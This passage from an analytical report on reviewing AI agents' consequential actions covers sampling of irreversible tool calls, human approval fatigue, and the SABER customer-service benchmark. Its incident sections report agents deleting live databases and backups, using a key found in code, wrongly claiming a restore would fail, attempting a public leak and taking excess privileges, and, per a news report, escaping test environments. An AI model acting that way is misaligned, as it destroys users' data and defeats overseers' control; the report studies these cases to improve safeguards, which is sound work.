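Developers and researchers describe an agent's tools in some detail, which suggests that they don't simply neglect the point where it acts on the world. But they seldom explain clearly how someone could stop an action or repair the damage.

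A document counted as clear about checkpoints only if it showed that a pause or review came before an important action. A general promise to keep a human involved counted as partial. An automatic retry didn't count as recovery, because it may repeat the harm. For the shop, a clear description would specify that a clerk approves any refund above $50 before the money leaves, and whether the clerk sees the order itself or only the agent's summary.

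The gap looks much smaller if partial descriptions count. Forty documents then mention recovery and 46 mention checkpoints, compared with 55 for tools. Few documents left these functions out altogether, but many described them vaguely. Some of the research papers had no reason to describe a complaints procedure, because they were about making agents more capable.

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that gave enough detail to analyze, so the 63 aren't a representative sample. One person did the main coding, and they don't report checking how often a second person would have agreed. Most importantly, they looked only at public material. A company may have good checkpoints that it doesn't describe, or describe checkpoints that don't work, so we can't tell from their figures how reviewers inside these companies spend their time.

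An outside auditor who plans a review from the documentation will probably find plenty of material on what the agent can do and little on how to stop it. If the auditor divides hours according to the amount of documentation, the permission checks and recovery code will get too few.

### Why findings cluster

Reviewers tend to find defects that are visible in a few lines, in files near the top of the list. There are several possible explanations, some much better supported by evidence than others.

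Ease of detection has the best observational support, since the kinds of defect that reviewers caught in Chromium OS were mostly ones that take little context to see. Only limited attention has experimental support. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, participants missed the discount defect more often when it came last, even though it was equally easy to understand in both positions.

Reviewers may also look for easy defects because they get credit for the number they find. In Mäntylä and Lassenius' study, the students' grades depended partly on how many defects they reported, and a larger share of their findings concerned maintainability than of those by the company's reviewers. But the students also had less experience and reviewed smaller programs in a different language, and the graders didn't reward long lists of redundant minor issues. Maintainability also already accounted for 77%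 of the findings at the company. Giving credit for the number of defects may make the clustering worse, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause.

Another possibility is C. Northcote Parkinson's law of triviality. In his satirical example from the 1950s, a committee approves a nuclear reactor within minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed, because everyone understands bicycle sheds. Long discussions of variable names would fit this pattern. But some results point the other way. Reviewers in Chromium OS were slightly more likely to catch a defect in a complex file than in a simple one, and Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed a bug fix had received somewhat more comments than other files. Neither result rules out the law, since reviewers could have focused their comments on the least important parts of those files.

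The contract alone may explain what outside auditors miss. If the shop pays an auditor to examine only the log viewer and the document retriever, the report won't cover the cleanup job. Anyone can check this by reading the contract. The code-review studies don't show how often contracts limit audits this way, because their reviewers were mostly working on their own projects or doing coursework.

Reviewers might also avoid the refund tool because they can't safely test it on the payment company's live service. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest this should be less of an obstacle than it seems. They judged that 77% of the failures in their sample could be reproduced with a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program, and almost all the failures needed no more than three machines. But anyone could run and inspect the open-source systems they studied, whereas the shop can't run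 the payment company's software. The shop could write a program that imitates the company's replies, including a lost confirmation, but it would only reproduce the problems its author thought of.

Testers prefer tests they can repeat, and a test that reads records is easier to repeat than one that deletes them, because someone has to restore the records after each deletion. Timing can also make a test unrepeatable, and about a quarter of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample didn't occur reliably even with the right sequence of events. The preference for repeatable tests may steer testers towards harmless actions, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

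The shop can act before it knows which explanation is right, but the remedies differ. Changing the order of files helps if the problem is attention, but not if the contract excludes the cleanup job.

### When cheap checks should come first

Reviewers have some reason to start with easy defects, since the allocation rule takes the detection rate into account. In the shop, the log viewer still doesn't come first, because its detection rate is five times the cleanup job's but its expected loss is less than a hundredth as large.

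The argument is much stronger for a quick check that covers every component at once. Yuan and colleagues wrote a tool called Aspirator that looks for simple mistakes in error handling. On a laptop, it checked each of nine large systems in less than 15 seconds. Other simple checks could also do some of a reviewer's work. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about a study of seven open-source projects, reports that tools could accurately detect 38% of the defects reviewers had raised.

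Suppose the shop had a set of automatic checks that took one hour to run and found 10% of the serious defects in every component. Running them before any other review would lower the $61,300 expected loss by about $6,100, while the first hour of reading the cleanup job would lower it by only about $2,000. After the full forty-hour review, which leaves an expected loss of $21,000, the checks would still remove $2,100, nearly five times as much as the last hour of reading. The checks would reduce the loss by less if they mostly found the same defects as the reviewers.

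Work on maintainability can also make serious defects easier to find. In the earlier example of a tangled cleanup job, even the best use of forty hours left an expected loss of $51,000. Suppose programmers spent ten of those hours making the code clearer, and this restored the original detection rate. Spending the other thirty hours reviewing the job would then leave an expected loss of about $26,000. The first ten hours might produce only complaints about names and structure, but they would be the most valuable part of the review. The programmers would have to test the rewritten code, since the changes could introduce new defects.

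Quick checks become a problem when a team treats them as the whole review. If a tool finds no empty error handlers, that is no evidence that the permission check covers the cleanup job. Before starting anything else, the team can guard against this mistake by reserving time to review the cleanup job.

### Do AI reviewers remove the problem?

An AI model can read code much faster than a person, so the shop may soon not need to choose which files to review. It could have a model read each file separately, so that no file came last, and repeat the whole review after every change. That would solve much of the shortage of attention, but some kinds of defect might still be harder to find than others.

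*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 534 files in which human reviewers had identified security defects. Its latest version compared seven language models with conventional tools that scan code for known patterns. The models did significantly better than the tools, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models were more successful with shorter files and with files containing security-related notes, so ease of detection mattered for them too.

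All of these models are now out of date, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. Yu and colleagues showed each model only one file at a time, because the complete change was usually too long for the models they started with. Defects that arise from how several files work together would therefore have been very hard to find. Current models can read much more at once, but a team that gives them one file at a time would reintroduce this limit.

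The test is also limited because it used only defects that human reviewers had already caught. It can therefore show how often models agree with reviewers, but not whether they find defects that reviewers miss, which matters more to the shop. A better test would use defects that reviewers missed, such as the 374 cases from Chromium OS, provided the models hadn't seen the later fixes during training.

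Even an excellent reader of code would not know some of the facts that determine how much could be lost, such as whether the shop has a working backup. The shop would have to tell the model, or give it enough access to test the backup.

If AI reviewers do find most of the defects, the shortage will be of people to fix them. In an early, small-scale example, Aspirator took a few minutes to find problems that could have taken developers months to fix. It found 121 bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems, along with 115 false alarms, but couldn't estimate how serious any of them were. Yuan and colleagues reported 171 of the problems to the developers. By the time of publication, the developers had fixed 73, confirmed another 70 but not yet fixed them, and rejected 17. One developer wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

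The shop would then need a rule for repairs. It could use much the same one as before, with the time needed to fix a defect in place of the time needed to find it. Suppose an AI reviewer reports three flaws:

| Flaw | Chance of harm this year | Loss if it happens | Hours to fix | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup job can ignore the age limit | 5% | $1,000,000 | 20 | $2,500 |
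| Log viewer misprints dates | 100% | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Refund tool can pay the wrong customer | 1% | $100,000 | 10 | $100 |

The shop should fix the cleanup job first, and fix the misprinted dates before the refund flaw. The refund flaw could cost a hundred times as much as the dates, but the dates are certain to cause trouble and take only an hour to fix. Ranking repairs only by the size of the possible loss would wrongly put the refund flaw ahead of the dates.

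The chances in the second column may be harder to estimate than the losses, particularly when an attacker could exploit the flaw. An attacker can run an AI reviewer too, and may find the same flaws before the shop repairs them. Keeping deleted records in a holding area for a week, as suggested earlier, would reduce the loss from every flaw that causes a wrong deletion, including those that no reviewer has found.

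## What deployed agents do, and incidents of lasting harm

The chance that a flaw in the shop's refund tool or cleanup job does harm depends partly on how often agents refund or delete anything. Two large studies from 2026 help estimate this, one by classifying what agents did and the other by counting the tools people installed for them. Neither measured harm, and most of the evidence about harm comes from individual incidents.

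### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from the company's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval, made 80% of the calls, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

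Claude assigned these labels based on the agent's instructions and the conversation up to each call, and it could answer that something was impossible to infer. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads a lot of human-written text even though no human is directing it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

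Labelling errors matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If Claude mislabelled eight in every thousand harmless calls as irreversible, it would report 0.8% even if no agent had done anything irreversible. If it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible calls, a reported 0.8% would mean a true share of 1.6%.

The right label also depends partly on facts outside the conversation. Claude can't usually see whether anyone has a working backup of the table an agent is deleting, and it can't always tell whether a call affected anything real. Anthropic could not check whether the financial trades in its sample went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Definitions add more uncertainty, since Zhai and colleagues would call the email to a customer compensatable.

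### What a single call can hide

Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it judged each call on its own. Claude could see the conversation that led up to a call, but not what the agent did next or in other requests.

Judging each action separately can hide harm that takes more than one step. An agent might write a script in one call and run it in another. Writing the file is easy to undo, and the command that runs it may look routine, even if the script deletes a year of order records. An agent might also delete old backups on Monday and a table on Tuesday. Deleting the backups looks harmless because the table still exists, and deleting the table looks recoverable because companies usually have backups.

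Irreversible actions also look rarer as a share of calls than as a share of tasks. If an agent made 100 calls per task, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of its tasks would include at least one irreversible action. Real calls aren't independent, and a few agents that only send emails could account for most of the 8,000 irreversible calls, so the true share of tasks may be much lower, but Anthropic's data aren't enough to determine it.

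Tasks with many calls also carry more weight in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for only a few percent. The shop's agent answers customers and pays refunds, so the shop should expect a share well above 0.8%.

The study also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and trading cryptocurrency without supervision 2.2. An average of 2.2 could include a few ruinous trades. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by one company wouldn't appear.

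The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and people's use of agents has changed quickly since. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up to April 2026. It builds on the earlier work but addresses the different question of how well people with and without programming experience can direct an agent.

### How much a human in the loop is worth

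The 73% figure is less reassuring because human involvement was lower on complex tasks. Some human involvement was present in 87% of calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most requests are probably safe, so this could be sensible. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

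Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic checker that replaces most of the requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people might take more care with their own data. Still, the experiment gives the shop a reason to test its approval step instead of assuming it works. The shop could occasionally add an obviously wrong refund to the queue, with the payment disabled, and see whether the clerk stops it.

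### The spread of tools that act

The other large study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), looked at what agents are equipped to do. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and sorted them into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

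Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools. Human validators with advanced degrees in machine learning agreed with 81% of its labels. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. The labels are reliable enough to follow a large trend, but not to classify any one tool with confidence.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. With these tools, the same mouse click can open a menu or confirm a payment.

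"Use" here means downloads, not calls. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a server with twenty tools and the agent only ever calls one, all twenty count equally. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

Stein estimated how much is at stake by matching each tool to an occupation and using a US government survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools supported occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than expected given its high stakes. The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of these servers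 handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is harder to reverse.

The survey rates people's jobs, though, not what the tools do. Stein notes that medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions, although both tasks belong to high-stakes occupations. Conversely, the shop's cleanup job would probably count as systems administration and get a medium rating, even though it is the component that could cost the shop $1 million. Stein suggests that future work should measure the reversibility and duration of actions, which would be much more useful to a reviewer.

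AI is also writing more of the tool code. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These signs included a coding agent credited as co-author and a configuration file for such an agent. The measure misses unlabelled help and counts servers where AI wrote only a few lines. But reviewers can no longer assume that a person has thought through every line of a tool, and new tools appear faster than anyone could read them.

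### How both figures can be true

Action tools can account for 65% of use while only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, because Stein's method counts the tools in each installation rather than the calls made to them, and some actions can be undone. Suppose a server has three tools, which read, edit and delete files. One installation counts as two uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, so the action share is 67%. If the agent then makes 1,000 calls, of which 800 read files, 192 make edits that it can undo, and 8 delete files that have no backup, 0.8% of the calls are irreversible.

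Agents don't necessarily use the tools they have, and most changes they make are probably easy to reverse. Stein counted public tools for agents built on any company's model, while Anthropic counted calls to its own models, including calls to tools that companies had built privately, so dividing one study's share by the other's would be meaningless.

For a reviewer, Stein's figure is a better guide to what agents could do, and Anthropic's to what they usually do. An unused deletion tool doesn't affect Anthropic's figure, but the model could still use it by mistake, as could an attacker who takes control.

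### Why random samples miss rare actions

Reviewers often study an agent by reading a random sample of its past calls. If a share *q* of all calls are irreversible, the chance that a sample of *n* calls contains none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 0.008, a reviewer who reads 200 random calls has about a one-in-five chance (0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20) of seeing no irreversible calls.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such call, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

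| Share of all calls | Chance that 200 random calls include none | Calls needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 20% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 29,956 |

The last row could describe the cleanup job. If the shop's agent makes 10,000 calls a month and one of them starts a deletion, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random calls, three months' worth, to be fairly sure of seeing a deletion.

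Most irreversible calls will be correct, so a reviewer will usually need to see many of them to find a mistake. If one in fifty is a mistake, such mistakes make up 0.016% of all calls, and a reviewer would need to check about 18,700 random calls for a 95% chance of finding one.

The reviewer can fix this by sorting the calls by type of effect before drawing the sample, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If the reviewer draws only from the irreversible calls, 149 are enough for the same 95% chance, less than a hundredth of the reading. The reviewer can read every call for very rare actions, such as the shop's deletions.

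To estimate the number of mistakes in the whole log, the reviewer then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a log holds 100,000 calls, 800 of them irreversible. The reviewer reads 150 of the irreversible calls and finds 3 mistakes, then reads 50 of the other calls and finds none. The estimate is 2% of the 800 irreversible calls plus 0% of the rest, or 16 mistakes in 100,000 calls. The unweighted rate of 3 mistakes in 200 calls, or 1.5%, is far higher because irreversible calls make up most of the sample but less than 1% of the log.

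The method depends on sorting calls accurately. Refunds and emails are easy to identify by the tool's name, but destructive shell commands aren't. If the sorting missed 80 of the 800 irreversible calls, they would be mixed in with more than 99,000 others, and a sample of 50 from that group would have only a 4% chance of including one. Calls should therefore be sorted by what they could change, taking into account any command or web address in their arguments, and calls that nobody can classify should go in a separate group.

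No sample of an agent's actions can include something the agent hasn't done yet. Similarly, code that has gone unused for years doesn't appear in a log of recent calls. In 2012, such code cost a trading firm more than $460 million.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software bought and sold shares without a human approving each trade, though it included no language model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure in unusual detail.

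Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Years earlier, it had included a function called Power Peg, which a counter stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to an earlier part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was filled.

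In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 for each order. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

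Knight could compensate for the trades only in the narrow sense of selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold, which cost more than $460 million. Other investors had meanwhile traded at prices that Knight's orders had distorted.

Reviewing only the new code probably wouldn't have prevented this, since the code worked wherever Knight had installed it. A careful reviewer might have asked what else the reused flag could switch on. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have caught the missed server, and retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the disconnected counter.

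A review that started from the effect, the router sending orders to the market, would have listed all the code on the servers that could reach that point, including Power Peg. It would then have looked for checks that could stop a wrong order. Knight checked orders in its customer interface and order-management system, before they reached the router, but didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A limit on orders leaving the router would have worked whatever the cause of the error, even if the reviewer had dismissed Power Peg as dead code.

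Knight reviewed its controls before the incident, but it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked. It never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This kind of review can't reveal a missing control. The case therefore supports starting reviews from effects, but it is one firm's failure and doesn't compare methods.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC said the case was its first under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

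### Replit, 2025

On July 18, 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, posted that an AI agent had deleted his company's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (reproduced in SFist, 2025). The agent belonged to Replit, a service for building software with AI.

The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the harness seems to have enforced it. The agent was supposed to be developing software, but it could also reach the live production database. When the model chose a destructive command, apparently nothing blocked it from running on the company's data.

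A reviewer who read only the deletion command would have found nothing wrong with it, because it deletes what its caller specifies. The weakness was in who could call it and on which database. The reviewer could have found this by listing the passwords available to the development agent and trying each one on a copy of the live system while a freeze was supposedly in force.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Fortune (2025) also reported better restoration and a new planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Separation would protect production data even if the model ignored its instructions again.

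Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that restoring the database wouldn't work. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. A model's opinion about whether an action is reversible is therefore poor evidence unless the model has the relevant facts.

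The SaaStr incident is often cited as an example of lasting harm, but it is better evidence of how irreversible harm could have happened. The title of its AI Incident Database entry ends by mentioning the loss of production data, so someone who classified incidents by title would count it as irreversible.

### Deletions in 2026

A year later, agents were still deleting live databases. No account of the 2026 cases below is as thorough as the SEC's order, so their details are less certain.

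In April, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), which apparently describes the same case, also puts the time at nine seconds. A person watching would hardly have had time to intervene.

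If Smith's account is right, a list of the tools PocketOS had officially given the agent wouldn't have revealed the danger. The agent could read files and run commands, and one of the files contained a key. A reviewer would have had to start from the database, identify which keys could delete it, and search for everywhere they were stored. They would also have had to check whether the same key could delete the backups. Many companies confirm that they have a backup without checking whether one mistake could destroy both copies.

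In July, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. The backups restored only part of the data, so the developer may have to work out what is missing. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions. If the test account's password hadn't worked on the production database, the agent's mistake would have produced an error message instead of data loss.

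Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season and months of work. The loss of creative work is harder to value than a trading loss.

The model chose the wrong action in all of these deletions, which is a fair argument for spending most of the review on the model. A better model might not have confused two databases. But the access that made the mistake so harmful was visible before the model acted, and removing it would also have protected the data from a different model or a careless employee.

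Anthropic describes three incidents inside the company that a check prevented. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, the agent needed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control.

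The checker stopped each action just before it took effect. The first case is the hardest to predict from a list of the agent's tools, because the agent improvised a disclosure after an ordinary failure. This gives reviewers another reason to read what happens when an upload or payment fails. Anthropic chose these examples to advertise the checker, so they show that such actions occur but not how often the checker misses them.

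### When a test acts on the world

Reviewers often move a dangerous trial into a test environment, but this prevents harm only if nothing in that environment can reach live systems. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using that data to generate prices automatically, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved and added a checklist item, but it didn't consider more broadly how to stop its other systems from sending wrong orders.

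Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Even when developers intend a run only as a test, an agent's calls can change outside systems if the network connections and passwords available to it allow this.

A review of the shop's agent should therefore cover the test setup too. The shop could invent a hundred customers but leave the email tool connected to the real mail server. If any of the invented addresses belonged to real people, the test would send them messages that nobody could take back. Asking the agent whether it is in a test would prove little, so before the first trial a reviewer could block all outgoing connections and confirm from outside the test environment that nothing gets through.

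Anthropic's study couldn't separate tests from real use, so some of the 8,000 irreversible calls may have affected only simulations, while some calls that customers meant as tests may have had real effects.

### What incident reports can't show

Collections of incidents are growing. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Reviewers can use such collections to find kinds of failure they hadn't considered, but not to estimate how likely those failures are.

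Nobody knows how many runs ended without incident, so the 188 cases can't be converted into a rate. The rate would be nearly 2% if agents with similar access had completed 10,000 runs, and about one in five million if they had completed a billion. Anthropic's 8,000 irreversible calls can't stand in for the total number of runs, because they come from one provider, cover a limited period, and have no record of which ones went wrong.

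Public cases also probably overrepresent dramatic deletions and underrepresent small losses and leaks of personal information. A deleted database is immediately obvious and makes a good story. A company whose agent has overpaid one refund in a hundred may not notice for months, and one whose agent emailed someone's address to a stranger may prefer not to disclose it. Cases in which someone restored a backup within minutes may never become public either, which would make agents' mistakes look less reversible than they are.

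A more basic problem with using these incidents to defend consequence weighting is that people selected them for lasting harm, so every one passes through code or access that can cause it. The collection would look the same even if such code had fewer defects than any other kind. The incidents can show how a wrong decision reached an effect and what was missing along the way, but not that reviewers who start from effects prevent more loss.

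Hindsight makes the missed opportunities look clearer than they were. Before the market opened on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". The SEC reasonably calls these emails a chance to find the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. To judge whether reading them would have been a good use of time, we would need to know how many similar messages didn't point to a real problem.

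After almost any incident, reviewers can identify a check that would have caught it. At Knight, it could have been a check of the installation, the reused flag, the old counter or the router's output. A firm with limited time for review has to choose among such checks before it knows which one it will need. Reviewers could test their judgment more fairly by writing down, before an incident, which paths they would examine and why. They could also describe a system to colleagues without its history and see whether the colleagues pick the path that later failed.

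The shop can calculate error rates for frequent actions from its own records. If it made 2,000 refunds last month and found 3 mistakes, its error rate is 0.15%, provided someone checked a proper sample instead of just waiting for complaints. Its cleanup job runs only once a month, so the records reveal much less about its safety. After twelve runs without an accident, the chance of failure per run could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The shop would learn more by running the job many times on copied records, with faults introduced on purpose.

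## Experiments on errors at state-changing steps

Experiments that run agents on a fixed set of tasks can record successes as well as failures, unlike collections of incidents. They can therefore test whether mistakes at state-changing steps matter more than other mistakes. *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, which examined whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure.

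### Extra and missing actions

The main tasks came from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to read and change a simulated database. Of the 15 tools in the retail version, 7 can change the database, as can 6 of the 13 in the airline version. The agent also has to follow a written policy on matters like refunds and baggage.

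Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with a successful run of the same task. They took the absolute difference between the numbers of state-changing actions in the two runs, then did the same for read-only actions. If the successful run cancels one booking and looks up three records, a run that cancels two bookings and looks up six records has one state-changing mismatch and three read-only mismatches.

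They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each mismatch changes the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, the result was

ln(odds of success) = *a* − 3.32 · (state-changing mismatches) − 0.21 · (read-only mismatches)

where *a* is a constant. One more state-changing mismatch multiplies the odds by about 0.04, a cut of 96%. An agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time would then succeed about 14% of the time. One more read-only mismatch cuts the odds by 19%, which lowers the 80% only to 76%. By this estimate, it takes about sixteen read-only mismatches to lower the odds as much as one state-changing mismatch.

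| Model | Tasks | Runs | Cut in odds per state-changing mismatch | Cut in odds per read-only mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 297 | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 690 | 92% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 297 | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 345 | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 297 | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 690 | 65% | 1% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the 96% and the 92%.) The three smallest read-only effects could easily be due to chance, while all six state-changing effects are large. State-changing actions made up only about 14 to 18% of all steps, so Cuadron and colleagues conclude that safeguards should concentrate on those actions.

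### How the grading shapes the result

To pass a task in τ-bench, the agent must leave the database in the one correct final state and include in its messages any facts the customer needed. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the policy allows only one of these requests. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right card, and if it mentions two amounts of money. It can look up any number of records and still pass.

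Under this rule, a missing write nearly always causes failure. So does an extra write, unless the tool rejects it or the agent later restores the record. An extra lookup can't change the database. The regression result therefore partly reflects the grading rule. If the graders had also failed agents for slow service, read-only actions would have looked more important even if the agents had behaved the same way.

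The mismatch count also misses some of the errors that would worry the shop most. A refund to the wrong customer is still one write, so it shows no mismatch if the successful run also has one write. The count also doesn't distinguish too many writes from too few, so an agent that gives up before paying a refund gets the same score as one that pays it twice. Paying twice loses money, while a missed refund mostly annoys a customer, who can ask again.

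Some of the answer keys were also wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for the benchmark, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent that followed the policy would have failed, and the regression would have recorded a missing state-changing action. Faulty keys like this make the link between such mismatches and failure look stronger than it is.

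Many of the customers' instructions were also too vague, for example telling the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer had two. After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and filled in the missing details, GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, without any change to the agent. The regression used the uncorrected tasks and included several runs of each. Since runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, 297 runs of 50 tasks are weaker evidence than 297 separate tasks would be.

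Even with a perfect answer key, a test that counts failures doesn't measure how much harm they cause. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* describes a pilot test with 80 scenarios and a damage score that accounts for how sensitive the affected resource is, how far the effect spreads and how much recovery costs. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but the agents' damage scores differed by a factor of 89. The exact factor isn't very meaningful because it depends on the weights the score's designers chose, but an auditor who ranked these agents by failure rate would have rated them equally safe.

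A bad write can also begin with a failed read. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes an experiment on a later version of the airline tasks, in which the researchers made lookups fail when the agent needed them. Some agents changed the database without the missing information and could still complete the task. A regression on the number of lookups would barely detect this, because failed and successful lookups each count as one action. The small coefficients in the last column of the table are therefore not evidence that reviewers can safely skip the code that reads data.

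### Checking only before a write

Cuadron and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors. Before each state-changing action, a second model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, restates the proposed action in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The method also summarises old parts of the conversation and brings back only what matters for the current request. Read-only actions go ahead without confirmation, so the customer answers an extra question only about once every six turns.

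On the corrected airline tasks, success rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On the corrected retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained about 11 points and GPT-5 gained less than 2, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost slightly more than 1.

To find out which part of the method helped, they switched the parts on separately for Qwen3-Thinking:

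| Corrected tasks | Neither | Reminder only | Confirmation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

The reminder and the confirmation helped about equally. On the airline tasks their effects added up, but on the retail tasks either one alone did slightly better than both together. Summarising was on throughout, so this comparison does not measure its contribution.

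These gains don't show that checking at state-changing steps helps more than checking at other steps, because reminding a model of the rules might help almost anywhere in a long conversation. To test this, the experiment would need a comparison group with the same number of reminders and questions at other steps, such as just before the agent looks up the policy.

The confirmation result probably also overstates how well the method works, because the simulated customer has detailed instructions about what to want and nothing to do but answer. Only a small share of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, which suggests that human approvers are much less attentive.

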